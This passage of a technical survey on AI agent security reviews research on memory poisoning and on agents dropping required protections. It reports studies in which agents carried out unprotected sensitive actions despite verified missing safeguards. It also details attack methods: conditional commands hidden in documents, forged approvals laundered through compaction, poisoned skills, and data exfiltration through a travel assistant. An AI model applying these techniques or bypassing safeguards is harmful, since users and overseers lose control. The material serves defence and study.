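The models differed greatly. Faults in the protective step raised the share of Qwen Plus runs without protection by 58.3 percentage points, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but this is little evidence of safety, because it had ignored the protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. The seven models included GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, and none from Anthropic, so these rates may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026. The incidents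 with Mythos 5 suggest that stronger models can still work around restrictions.

A second experiment tested whether clearer failure reports would help. It used four of the models in 1,296 runs and varied how often the protective step failed and how the tool reported the failure. Clearer reports made little difference overall. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs when the tool reported a definite failure, and in 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown result.

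Ma and colleagues also gave agents digitally signed evidence of whether the protection was in place. With this evidence, DeepSeek Flash dropped the protection in no runs, down from 6 of 36 when the result was unknown. GPT-4o mini did not improve. In 68 runs, agents went ahead with an unprotected action after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection more often after repeated faults, in 7 of 36 runs after one fault and 20 of 36 after three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping it in 13 of 36 runs after one fault and 11 of 36 after three.

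The study presents this as a security threat in which an attacker disables a protective service, perhaps by using up a request limit that several applications share. The attacker doesn't need to give the agent any instructions. An ordinary outage could have the same effect, and agents sometimes omitted protections even in the runs without faults.

In a third experiment, Ma and colleagues added code that refused any sensitive action without its required protection. Four models completed 864 scheduled runs, some with this check and some without. All 97 cases of missing protection occurred in runs without the check. A correctly built check should produce this result, so how much work the agents still finished is more informative.

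When the protective step failed and the system only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. It completed 21 of 33 when the system also explained which protection was missing and suggested safe ways to continue. With the same change, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents had the same recovery tools in both versions, so the improvement came from the guidance. The check protects only the actions that pass through it, so an agent with an upload tool outside it could still send a file unscanned.

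## How false information gets into an agent's memory

Saving a note is also an action, but it often lacks the kind of check that Ma and colleagues run before file changes and uploads. Dash and colleagues found that an agent's software typically stores whatever the model selects without inspecting it.

### A store and two functions

Dash and colleagues define a memory system as

M = (S, W, R)

where S is the persistent store, W is the write function and R is the retrieval function. W takes the context and produces an update to the store. R takes a query, such as the user's next request, and returns some of the stored entries. An attacker needs both functions to cooperate: W has to store the false content with its meaning intact, and R has to return it in a later session. An entry that R never returns does no harm.

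Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide writing to memory into two steps. The system first extracts information that may be useful later, then fits it into the existing memory by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding entries of little use. A write can therefore change old entries as well as add new ones, so a false entry might replace a true one.

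### Facts, experiences and procedures

Dash and colleagues distinguish three types of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory records what the agent did and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds reusable task instructions, often called skills, which the agent loads when a new task seems to match.

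The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates these types with an agent that handles product returns. The agent records each return as an experience. After hundreds of similar returns, it might infer a general rule about who qualifies for an express replacement and store that rule as a fact. A stored script for processing a return is a procedure. According to the survey, the step from individual records to general rules is fragile and hard to validate.

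Procedures carry the most risk because they directly control what the agent does. A false fact influences the agent's reasoning, but the model may still weigh it against other information. A harmful step in a procedure can run whenever the agent follows that procedure, possibly on every task that resembles the original one. Some agents revise their procedures after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that such an agent treats any step that ran without an error as validated, so later revisions may depend on the harmful step.

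*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) raised this concern before today's skills existed. It called writing to procedural memory, in which it included the model's weights and the agent's code, "significantly riskier" than writing to the other types, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Skills are often plain text files, but the agent follows them as instructions, so much of the warning still applies.

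Converting an experience into a procedure can also make the harmful part harder to recognise. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to judge 65 poisoned task records and the 264 skills that a system called SkillX produced from them. The model flagged 98.5% of the records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills. Each record yielded about four skills, so some of the unflagged ones may have lacked the harmful step. With another system, the share flagged fell less, from 100% to 44.4%. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80.0% of the effects that worked through skills persisted.

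An attacker may need to poison more than one record to achieve this. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two other systems that learn skills from past tasks. When 3 of the 30 records in a batch were poisoned, the unwanted behaviour appeared in the resulting skill in 91.0% of trials with one system and 61.5% with the other. A single poisoned record was much less effective. The researchers examined the text of the skills without running them, so these rates don't show how often an agent would do harm.

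### Four write channels

A write channel is a route by which content enters persistent memory. Dash and colleagues identify four, which differ in what triggers the write and who decides what the agent stores.

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction to remember something, which both triggers the write and specifies what the agent stores. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* advises users who want the agent to remember something to just ask, but a model may also obey such a request when it appears in an email or on a web page. Dash and colleagues call writes through this channel direct. They call writes through the other channels inferred, because the model's own judgement determines what enters memory.

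An agent may also have a standing instruction in its system message to save whatever seems relevant. Anything the agent reads during a task can then trigger a write if the model judges it relevant. HERMES, an agent developed by Nous Research, works this way. According to the developer's *Persistent Memory*, HERMES saves preferences, corrections, project conventions and facts about its environment without being asked. Users can require approval for each write, but this setting is off by default.

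False information can also enter memory when the agent summarises a long session. An event in the software triggers the summary, such as the context nearing its maximum size or the session ending. The compaction prompt contains instructions on what to keep, which the model interprets. Just before compaction, OpenClaw also prompts the agent to save important context to a file. An attacker can influence the timing with a long document, which helps fill the context and may trigger compaction while the hostile text is still there.

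Summaries can also obscure who said what within a continuing session. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software put the summary into the new context as a user message, although a model had written it from both the user's words and outside text.

In the remaining channel, the agent saves a finished task as a procedure because of how the task went. For example, it may have found a new workflow, recovered from an error, received a correction or simply succeeded. The agent itself judges whether the steps are worth reusing. In HERMES, a background review runs after the agent responds and can write both notes and skills. If a user asks the agent to turn a task into a skill, Dash and colleagues count that as an explicit instruction instead.

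### Nine vulnerabilities

Dash and colleagues trace the weakness of these channels to nine vulnerabilities: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding system.

- Model: it can't reliably separate instructions from data, and it can't reliably tell which source a piece of text came from.
- Prompts: the policy on what to save is vague, and the compaction prompt doesn't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.
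- System: no check stands between the decision to write and the store, all sources share one context, outsiders can influence when compaction happens, no check stands between a finished task and a new skill, and repeated use can reinforce a poisoned skill.

In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested the components that summarise conversations in nine coding agents. Five combine the conversation into a single text before a model summarises it, and label who wrote each part in ordinary words that an attacker can imitate. In these five, a forged approval entered the summary as the user's own instruction in 87–100% of trials. The other four store each message's author in a separate data field that outside text can't alter, and the same attack never succeeded against them.

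The models in the five vulnerable agents therefore had little chance of identifying the source, because the software had discarded that information. Keeping the source information until the summarising step isn't a complete solution either. Codex, one of the four agents that resisted the forged approval, also appears in the recordings by Fei and colleagues, where the summary came back as a user message.

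### Strong and weak signals

Dash and colleagues distinguish strong-signal from weak-signal memory poisoning. In a strong-signal attack, the hostile text contains a recognisable pattern that a classifier could in principle find in the raw input. In a weak-signal attack, the text looks like legitimate content, and the agent stores it because it seems worth keeping.

Strong-signal attacks are explicit commands to remember something, conditional commands that take effect after the user gives an ordinary reply, and claims repeated so often that they appear important in a summary. Weak-signal attacks are fabricated facts, fabricated records of past successes, and harmful steps hidden in a task that the agent turns into a procedure. A false company policy in an otherwise normal manual would be a weak-signal attack because it gives the agent no command.

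The division is useful but rough. Dash and colleagues class repeated claims as strong, but their instructions for generating test cases include some in which each repetition blends into the surrounding text. A classifier would have much more trouble detecting these than an explicit command.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any system can do if it sees only text. Their proof concerns software that decides whether an agent may use a value it has read, such as an account number. Let P_L be the probability distribution of the text when a legitimate source wrote the record containing that value, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities that the software accepts the value in each case. Then

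p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different two distributions are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If an attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine records perfectly, and nothing else in the text reveals the author, the distance is 0. The software will then accept the false value as often as a genuine one, however capable its model is.

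The same reasoning applies to a filter that uses only a record's text to decide whether to store it. Such a filter can still detect some false records, because many attackers will imitate genuine records imperfectly. The reasoning doesn't apply to a system that identifies a record's source from something other than the text.

Fei and colleagues found that leading models writing summaries flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive a payment, but the agent read a notice that gave an attacker's account instead, presented as information rather than as an instruction. When two models wrote payment rules from the summary, the rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with the other. Rules written from the user's own words never allowed it.

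HERMES now scans notes for known signs of injection and data theft before saving them, according to Nous Research. This may stop some explicit commands, but a plausible false fact can be free of these signs. The injection detectors Dash and colleagues tested also generally did worse on weak signals.

### How MPBench measures poisoning

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure whether hostile content enters memory and whether it then has an effect. It contains 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each type of attack except poisoned procedures, which have 240. The cases cover work such as email, web browsing, calendar management and running code. Each case has two stages:

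1. The agent performs a task that involves reading hostile content. Afterwards, a separate model compares the entries in memory with the attacker's intended instruction and decides whether any of them has the same meaning.
2. In a new session, the user makes a request related to the stored entry. The attack succeeds at this stage if the agent's response reflects the attacker's instruction, whether through an action, a tool call or its written answer.

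The write rate comes from the first stage. Dash and colleagues call the second stage's rate the retrieval success rate and calculate it only for cases where the write succeeded. This rate measures more than retrieval, because the entry also has to influence the response.

The tests covered OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with default prompts and memory settings. OpenClaw had no channel for turning tasks into procedures, so the attack that uses this channel applied only to HERMES.

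| Type of attack | Signal | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: later influence | HERMES: write | HERMES: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Fabricated fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
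| Fabricated experience | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Poisoned procedure | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The averages give each type of attack equal weight. Leaving out poisoned procedures would raise the HERMES averages slightly, to 68.33% and 65.30%, so the extra channel doesn't explain the gap between the agents.

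Strong-signal attacks work better on OpenClaw on average, as Dash and colleagues conclude, but fabricated experiences entered its memory more often than explicit commands did. On HERMES, only explicit commands had a lower write rate than procedures. The argument that procedures are the most dangerous depends on what they can do once stored, which MPBench doesn't measure.

### Why HERMES was easier to poison

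Dash and colleagues attribute the gap between HERMES and OpenClaw mainly to two design choices. One is HERMES's more permissive policy on what to save, which matters most for content without a command. HERMES stored fabricated facts in 64.50% of cases, compared with 8.33% for OpenClaw.

HERMES also loads its saved notes into the system message at the start of every session, so a poisoned note enters the context even if the agent never searches for it. The tested version of OpenClaw retrieved memories only when the model called a search tool.

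Conditional commands show how much this can matter. HERMES stored them in 76.00% of cases, and the stored entry influenced the later session in 92.76% of those. The chance of both is

0.7600 × 0.9276 ≈ 0.705

or about 70%. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost as often, in 67.89% of cases, but the same calculation gives only about 9%. Almost all of the difference for this attack came after the write. Averaging the same product over all the types of attack gives about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

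The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either cause. The two agents differ in many ways, and Dash and colleagues didn't run tests to separate them, for example by repeating the experiment with automatic loading turned off in HERMES. They also suggest that HERMES was easier to poison because it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters. Nous Research's current documentation describes that figure as the notes file's size limit. When a new entry would exceed it, the software returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove other entries before trying again.

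### How far the results apply

All the MPBench results come from one model. By late 2026, leading models resisted injected instructions much better than earlier ones, so they might store fewer explicit commands. This resistance probably helps less against fabricated facts, which contain no instruction to resist.

The test conditions also differ from ordinary use. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the hostile content beside the user's request in a labelled block, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. In a real deployment, the content would arrive through a tool, perhaps without a warning. The later request was always related to the poisoned entry, which gave the entry a good chance of affecting the response. Some of the rates for later influence are also based on few cases. OpenClaw stored only about 50 of the 600 fabricated facts, so its 5.93% rate represents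 roughly three responses.

Two agents are a narrow basis for general conclusions. However, Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, although the effects differed greatly.

OpenClaw's memory has also changed since these tests. It now loads a file of long-term notes at the start of each session, which would make poisoned notes more influential if the explanation by Dash and colleagues is right. But OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* also describes labels that record where each entry came from, and a rule that keeps entries labelled untrusted out of that file. The software does not track sources while the agent is answering its owner, though, so text that the agent derives from a web page during that time can receive the owner's label. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that these checks don't stop every poisoning attack.

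## What poisoned memory does in later sessions

Once stored, a false entry still has to survive the memory system's updates, return to the agent's context and change what the agent does. Many poisoned entries fail at one of these steps. Some memory systems store almost all of them but seldom return them to the agent. When an entry is returned, the agent often ignores it.

Many poisoned entries fail somewhere along this path. Some memory systems store almost all of them but seldom return them to the agent. Agents also often ignore the entries they do receive.

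### Persistence and propagation

Poison can reach a later session through the original entry or through copies of it. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the memory system retrieves an entry that it created or changed at the end of the poisoned session. They call it propagation when the system later writes the poison into a new entry or a previously harmless one.

A poisoned memory can lead to new entries without further work from the attacker. In the earlier invoice example, suppose the agent has stored the false preference and sends an invoice to the attacker's address. When the session ends, the memory system processes the session's record and may note that the user's invoices go to this address. This new entry is harder to recognise as hostile because it accurately describes what the agent did, and it remains even if someone deletes the original preference.

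### How MemoryDojo follows the poison

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to trace memory poisoning through this whole process. It joins tasks from AgentDojo's four domains (office work, travel, banking and messaging) into 155 sequences called trajectories. Each task runs in a separate session with a fresh context, so earlier sessions can influence it only through memory or changes they made to files, calendars and accounts. Of the 155 trajectories, 93 stay within one domain and 31 mix all four. The other 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversations.

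Each run has one poisoned tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker's goals are simple and easy to check, such as transferring $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

The benchmark supports five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM stores each session as a note and links related notes.
- Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people, things and the relations between them.
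- Letta keeps a small core memory that is always in the context, along with larger stores that it searches.
- Mem0 extracts short facts from each session.
- Memora extracts facts too, but links them to fuller records of the original sessions.

To define the measures, suppose there are N runs. Run j has Tⱼ sessions, and the poison enters in session t₀ⱼ. The total number of later sessions is then

L = Σⱼ (Tⱼ − t₀ⱼ)

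MemoryDojo's main measures are as follows, with t covering only the sessions after the poisoned one.

- Insertion success is (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ, where sⱼ is 1 if the memory contains the poison after the poisoned session and 0 if it doesn't.
- Retrieval success is (1/L) Σⱼ Σₜ uⱼₜ, where uⱼₜ is 1 if the system retrieves any poison for session t.
- Task-level reach is (1/L) Σⱼ Σₜ zⱼₜ, where zⱼₜ is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in session t.
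- Behavioural reach is (1/N) Σⱼ maxₜ zⱼₜ, the share of runs in which the agent carries out the goal in at least one later session.

A language model checks whether an entry contains the poison, counting rewritten and partial versions as well as exact copies. Retrieval success covers all runs, including those in which the system never stored the poison. MPBench's later-influence rate covers only successful writes, so the two benchmarks' figures are not directly comparable.

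### Results within one domain

Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, which served as the agent, wrote the memory systems' entries and judged the results. The table shows the results for unoptimised poison when all tasks came from one domain.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that led to action | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
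|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

The share of later tasks affected is the product of the two columns before it. For A-MEM,

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.210

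so the agent carried out the attacker's goal in about 21% of later tasks. The same multiplication gives Graphiti's 7.76%.

Memory gives an attack more chances to work. With A-MEM, the agent acted on the poison in 25.27% of runs during the session where it first read the poison, and in 45.70% of runs during at least one later session. With Letta and Mem0, however, the immediate effect was more common than any later one.

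The effects were also concentrated in certain runs. If every later task with A-MEM had an independent 21% chance of going wrong, a run with four later tasks would have a 61% chance of at least one failure, and most runs had four or more. Only 45.70% of runs actually had a failure, which suggests that the poisoned memory affected some runs repeatedly. The pattern was stronger with Letta, where the shares of tasks and runs affected were nearly equal. An agent that has followed a false entry once is therefore likely to do so again.

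Copies of the poison appeared with all five systems. They were in about 40% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals and 18% of Graphiti's, usually alongside the original entry. Only 8% or less of retrievals contained copies without the original. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved notes out of the record it passes to the memory system, so these copies came from what the agent wrote, did or read during the session. A product that saves retrieved notes again might spread poison faster.

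Optimising the poison increased the share of later tasks affected with every system, from 15.30% to 46.26% for Letta but only from 7.76% to 9.31% for Graphiti. Copies also became more common, and Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction can make it look like an established practice. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the copies from the effect of the new wording.

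### Why storage alone predicts little

A-MEM and Graphiti stored the poison almost equally often, and the agent was almost equally likely to act on it once it was retrieved. The difference between 21% and 8% of later tasks came almost entirely from retrieval. A-MEM's search returns the session notes themselves, which can contain much of the original text. Graphiti also keeps the original text, but its search returns only the relations it has extracted. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the poison word for word but did not include it in the facts it returned to the agent.

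A search can also retrieve a poisoned entry indirectly. Memora's search may find a harmless fact and then add the full session linked to it, including any poison in that session. Checking only the facts that match the query would miss that poison.

Agents don't always act on the poisoned memory they retrieve. When Yang and colleagues tried optimised poison on other models, GLM-5.3-Flash with Letta retrieved it for every later task but acted on it in 15.09% of them. GPT-5.4-mini with Graphiti retrieved it for 38.08% of later tasks and acted on it in 0.28%.

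Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, found a similar pattern with a different test. They gave an agent resembling OpenClaw a hostile request in one session, deleted the conversation but kept the agent's files and memory, and then started a new session with an ordinary request. Across 486 cases and five models, the agent stored the hostile content 77.4% of the time. Stored content entered the later session's context 86.3% of the time, and once there, it achieved the attacker's goal 64.6% of the time. Overall, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time.

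In the shopping tests, Llama-3.1-8B stored the content in 96.3% of cases and GLM-5.1 in only 37.0%. But the attack succeeded more often overall with GLM (34.6%) than with Llama (28.4%), because GLM nearly always acted on what it had stored. A test that measured only storage would have wrongly ranked Llama as the more vulnerable model.

Content stored in files that the agent always loads entered every later context, while content that the agent had to search for did so only about half the time. This supports Dash and colleagues' explanation for HERMES, which loads its notes automatically.

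The attacker's goal made an even larger difference. Attacks that supplied a false fact succeeded in 73.6% of cases, those that changed an action in 35.5%, and those that tried to change the agent's preferences in 6.8%. Xie and colleagues argue that an agent readily accepts a new fact, whereas a false preference has to override the criteria it already uses to choose.

### When the later task matches the poison

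Agents act on poisoned memory much more often when the later task is exactly the kind the poison concerns. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code in *MemHarmBench*, each with two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers then remove the note and ask for an expense summary in a new session.

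In MemHarmBench, once outside content had planted a rule in memory, agents followed it in 59.38% to 76.39% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. These figures exclude attempts that failed to plant the rule. MemoryDojo's comparable figures for unoptimised poison are between 14% and 24%, but MemHarmBench's conditions favour the attacker more. Its later tasks always require the decision that the rule addresses. It counts a rule as stored only if the memory entry preserves all of it, while MemoryDojo accepts fragments. In the first session, the agent is also explicitly asked to adopt a working convention, with a second attempt if the rule isn't stored.

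Most of these failures would be hard for a user to notice. In 55.71% of the later tasks, the agent followed the attacker's rule, completed the requested work and did nothing else unusual. The expense summary, for example, would be complete but sent to the wrong recipient.

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with a newer model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in Claude Code. A seller's image on a web page contained a request that the agent remember to rank a poor product first. In a new session without the image, the agent ranked that product first in 40.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. When the same request appeared in ordinary text, the rate was 42.5%. This test covers only one kind of decision, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to older models.

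### Other domains and longer histories

An agent that stores a poisoned memory during one kind of work may retrieve it during another. Yang and colleagues tested this with the mixed trajectories, running each one separately with each domain's attacker goal. They then repeated the runs with a memory that already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation (roughly 500 messages).

The table gives the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

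| Memory system | Tasks in the goal's domain | Tasks in other domains | All later tasks | All later tasks, after harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.34% | 3.54% | 8.24% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 24.04% | 3.24% | 8.44% | 5.32% |
| Letta | 38.06% | 6.37% | 14.29% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 17.57% | 2.72% | 6.43% | 2.58% |
| Graphiti | 10.94% | 0.00% | 2.73% | 1.54% |

These figures may not be comparable with those in the earlier table because Yang and colleagues don't say which version of the poison they used, but they describe a general decline from the single-domain tests, which fits only the optimised results.

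With four of the five memory systems, poison also affected tasks outside its own domain, but much less often. This was mainly because the agent was more likely to ignore it. A-MEM retrieved the poison for 66.00% of tasks in other domains, but the agent acted on only 5.37% of those retrievals, compared with 27.26% in the poison's own domain. An instruction about bank transfers probably seems less relevant when the agent is comparing rental cars.

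The harmless history hardly changed how often the systems stored the poison, but it gave them many more entries to choose from at retrieval. For A-MEM and Memora, retrieval of the poison fell by more than 30 percentage points, while the agent remained about as likely to act on what it retrieved. With Memora, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45.16% of runs, even though only 5.32% of tasks were affected.

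Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no affected tasks. It still stored the poison in 95.97% of runs, but its retrieval rate fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the agent acted on none of the roughly 200 remaining retrievals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced which new information Letta promoted to its core memory and how it summarised it. Outside core memory, the poison was ranked against all other entries in searches.

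When the poison did get in, core memory made its effect last longer. In the mixed trajectories without a history, the effect faded over time in the other four systems, but Letta's agent was still carrying out the attacker's goal in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

The fall to zero comes from one configuration, one model and one set of histories, so it doesn't establish that a full memory protects an agent. *MemPoison* (2026) reports tests of Mem0 and MemGPT, the design behind Letta, with up to 500 earlier records. More records reduced the effect of the poison, but corruption rates with 500 records were still between 39% and 44%. The added records also made the systems worse at finding useful memories. Changing Mem0's search method reduced its corruption rate to about 21%.

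The effect can also survive a short gap. In tests with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues placed four unrelated sessions between the hostile content and the later task. When the agent had initially stored the rule, the rate at which it followed the rule fell from 70.0% to 60.0% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Poisoned memory can do harm even when the agent never carries out the attacker's goal. After the runs with a harmless history, Yang and colleagues asked a question about the earlier conversations. Poisoning made the answers less accurate with A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0. The agents still completed ordinary tasks almost as well as before, so task performance would be a poor warning sign.

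### Demonstrations on commercial products

Memory poisoning works on commercial products as well as in benchmarks. Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Google's Gemini in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red). Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while processing untrusted material. Rehberger got around this by hiding a conditional command in a document.

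When he asked Gemini to summarise the document, the command became part of the conversation. Gemini didn't save anything until he gave an ordinary reply, which it treated as permission. It stored a false nickname, age and opinions, and gave the false age when he asked how old he was.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory and gave users a page for reviewing what it had stored. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), a February entry in an incident database, therefore goes too far in describing the corruption as permanent.

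Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a more harmful result in October 2025. In Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, the target was a travel assistant that the team had built on Amazon Bedrock, a service for developing AI applications. The attack ran as follows:

1. The user asked the assistant to read a web page that contained hidden instructions.
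2. The assistant answered normally, but the summary that it wrote at the end of the session included the instructions.
3. Bedrock loaded this summary into the assistant's system instructions in the next session.
4. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server.

The assistant sent the data with its web-reading tool, and the user saw only a successful booking. Developers can keep such summaries for up to 365 days, so an attack like this could take effect months later.

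Unit 42 used a minimally protected setup without Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter for hostile text, and stated that the attack was not a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that Guardrails provides effective protection when its policy against prompt attacks is turned on, and Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate this specific attack. But Unit 42 published no results with those protections turned on, and its parent company sells competing ones. The demonstration shows that the full attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed against a protected assistant.

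### Attempts by real companies

Companies have also tried to influence assistants' memories for commercial gain, which Microsoft (2026) calls "AI recommendation poisoning". They put buttons on their websites that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

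Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Some of the prompts inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that site owners can install, marketed as a way to increase a site's visibility in AI answers.

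These prompts reach the model as the user's message, although the user didn't write them and may not have read them. Training a model to trust the user over outside text would therefore give little protection.

Microsoft counted attempted poisonings, not successful ones. It did not publish how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Its account of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft also reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

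Experiments give mixed evidence on whether such a stored recommendation would work. In Xie and colleagues' tests, attempts to change an agent's preferences succeeded in only 6.8% of cases, but the image in Wang and colleagues' test led Claude Haiku 5.5 to rank a poor product first in 40.0% of cases. In their prompts, the companies mostly ask for less than that. An assistant that remembers a site as trustworthy might simply cite it more often, and a user would have little reason to suspect a stored instruction.

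## Detecting failure from text and behaviour

Users are unlikely to notice a poisoned memory if the agent still completes their ordinary tasks, so developers add detectors for signs of an attack.

A detector can examine the text an agent reads, the sequence of actions it takes, or the evidence behind an action it proposes. In the office example, a text detector could flag the attacker's email before the model read it. A detector that follows actions could flag a message to an unfamiliar address if it came just after the agent opened the mailbox. One that examines evidence could trace that address back to the attacker's email. Developers who run a model on their own machines can also monitor its internal activity.

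A detector can prevent harm only if it raises the alarm before the action runs. Reviewing the logs later can only show what has already happened, as when Anthropic found the false police tip 72 days after its model sent it.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can miss a hostile item or flag a harmless one. Two rates measure how well it avoids these errors:

true positive rate = hostile items flagged / all hostile items

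false positive rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items

Neither rate is enough to judge a detector by itself, since a detector that flags everything has a true positive rate of 100%. Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

The rates also depend on what counts as an item. If an agent reads dozens of emails in each task, a false positive rate of 1% per email will disrupt far more work than one of 1% per task.

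### Injection detectors tested on memory poisoning

Dash and colleagues used MPBench, their benchmark for memory poisoning, to test four defences that other researchers had built against prompt injection. PIGuard is a trained classifier. DataFilter and CommandSans try to remove instructions from outside text. PromptArmor examines the text with a 70-billion-parameter language model. Dash and colleagues also retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning.

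| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, adapted | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, adapted | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
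| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

Of the original versions, PromptArmor had the best balance. DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as poisoned ones. All four were much worse at catching weak-signal attacks, which look like legitimate content, than strong-signal ones.

The overall rates come from a test set with about three strong-signal attacks for every two weak-signal ones. A real attacker can use only weak signals, in which case the relevant rate for PromptArmor is 42.50% rather than the overall 67.67%.

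Training on the right examples helps some detectors. After adaptation, PIGuard caught more than twice as many weak-signal attacks as before, and CommandSans caught more attacks while its false positive rate fell from 45.00% to 8.67%. Dash and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adaptation brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural. This is a fair description of PromptArmor, which became slightly worse. Every adapted detector still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

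Detectors miss plausible false facts because the evidence against them is usually outside the text. In one of the benchmark's examples, a network manual names a website where staff should re-enter their passwords. The sentence reads like ordinary IT policy and gives the agent no command. To recognise it as false, a detector would need information about which websites the company uses. Without that information, it is subject to the limit that Fei and colleagues proved for software that processes only text.

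### When attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent reads 10,000 items, of which 10 are poisoned, and that PromptArmor performs as it did on MPBench. The expected results are:

- correct alarms: 10 × 0.6767 ≈ 7
- misses: 10 − 7 = 3
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.0100 ≈ 100

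Fewer than 7% of the alarms would be correct. In general, if π is the share of items that are hostile, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one false alarm per 1,500 harmless items, for half the alarms to be correct.

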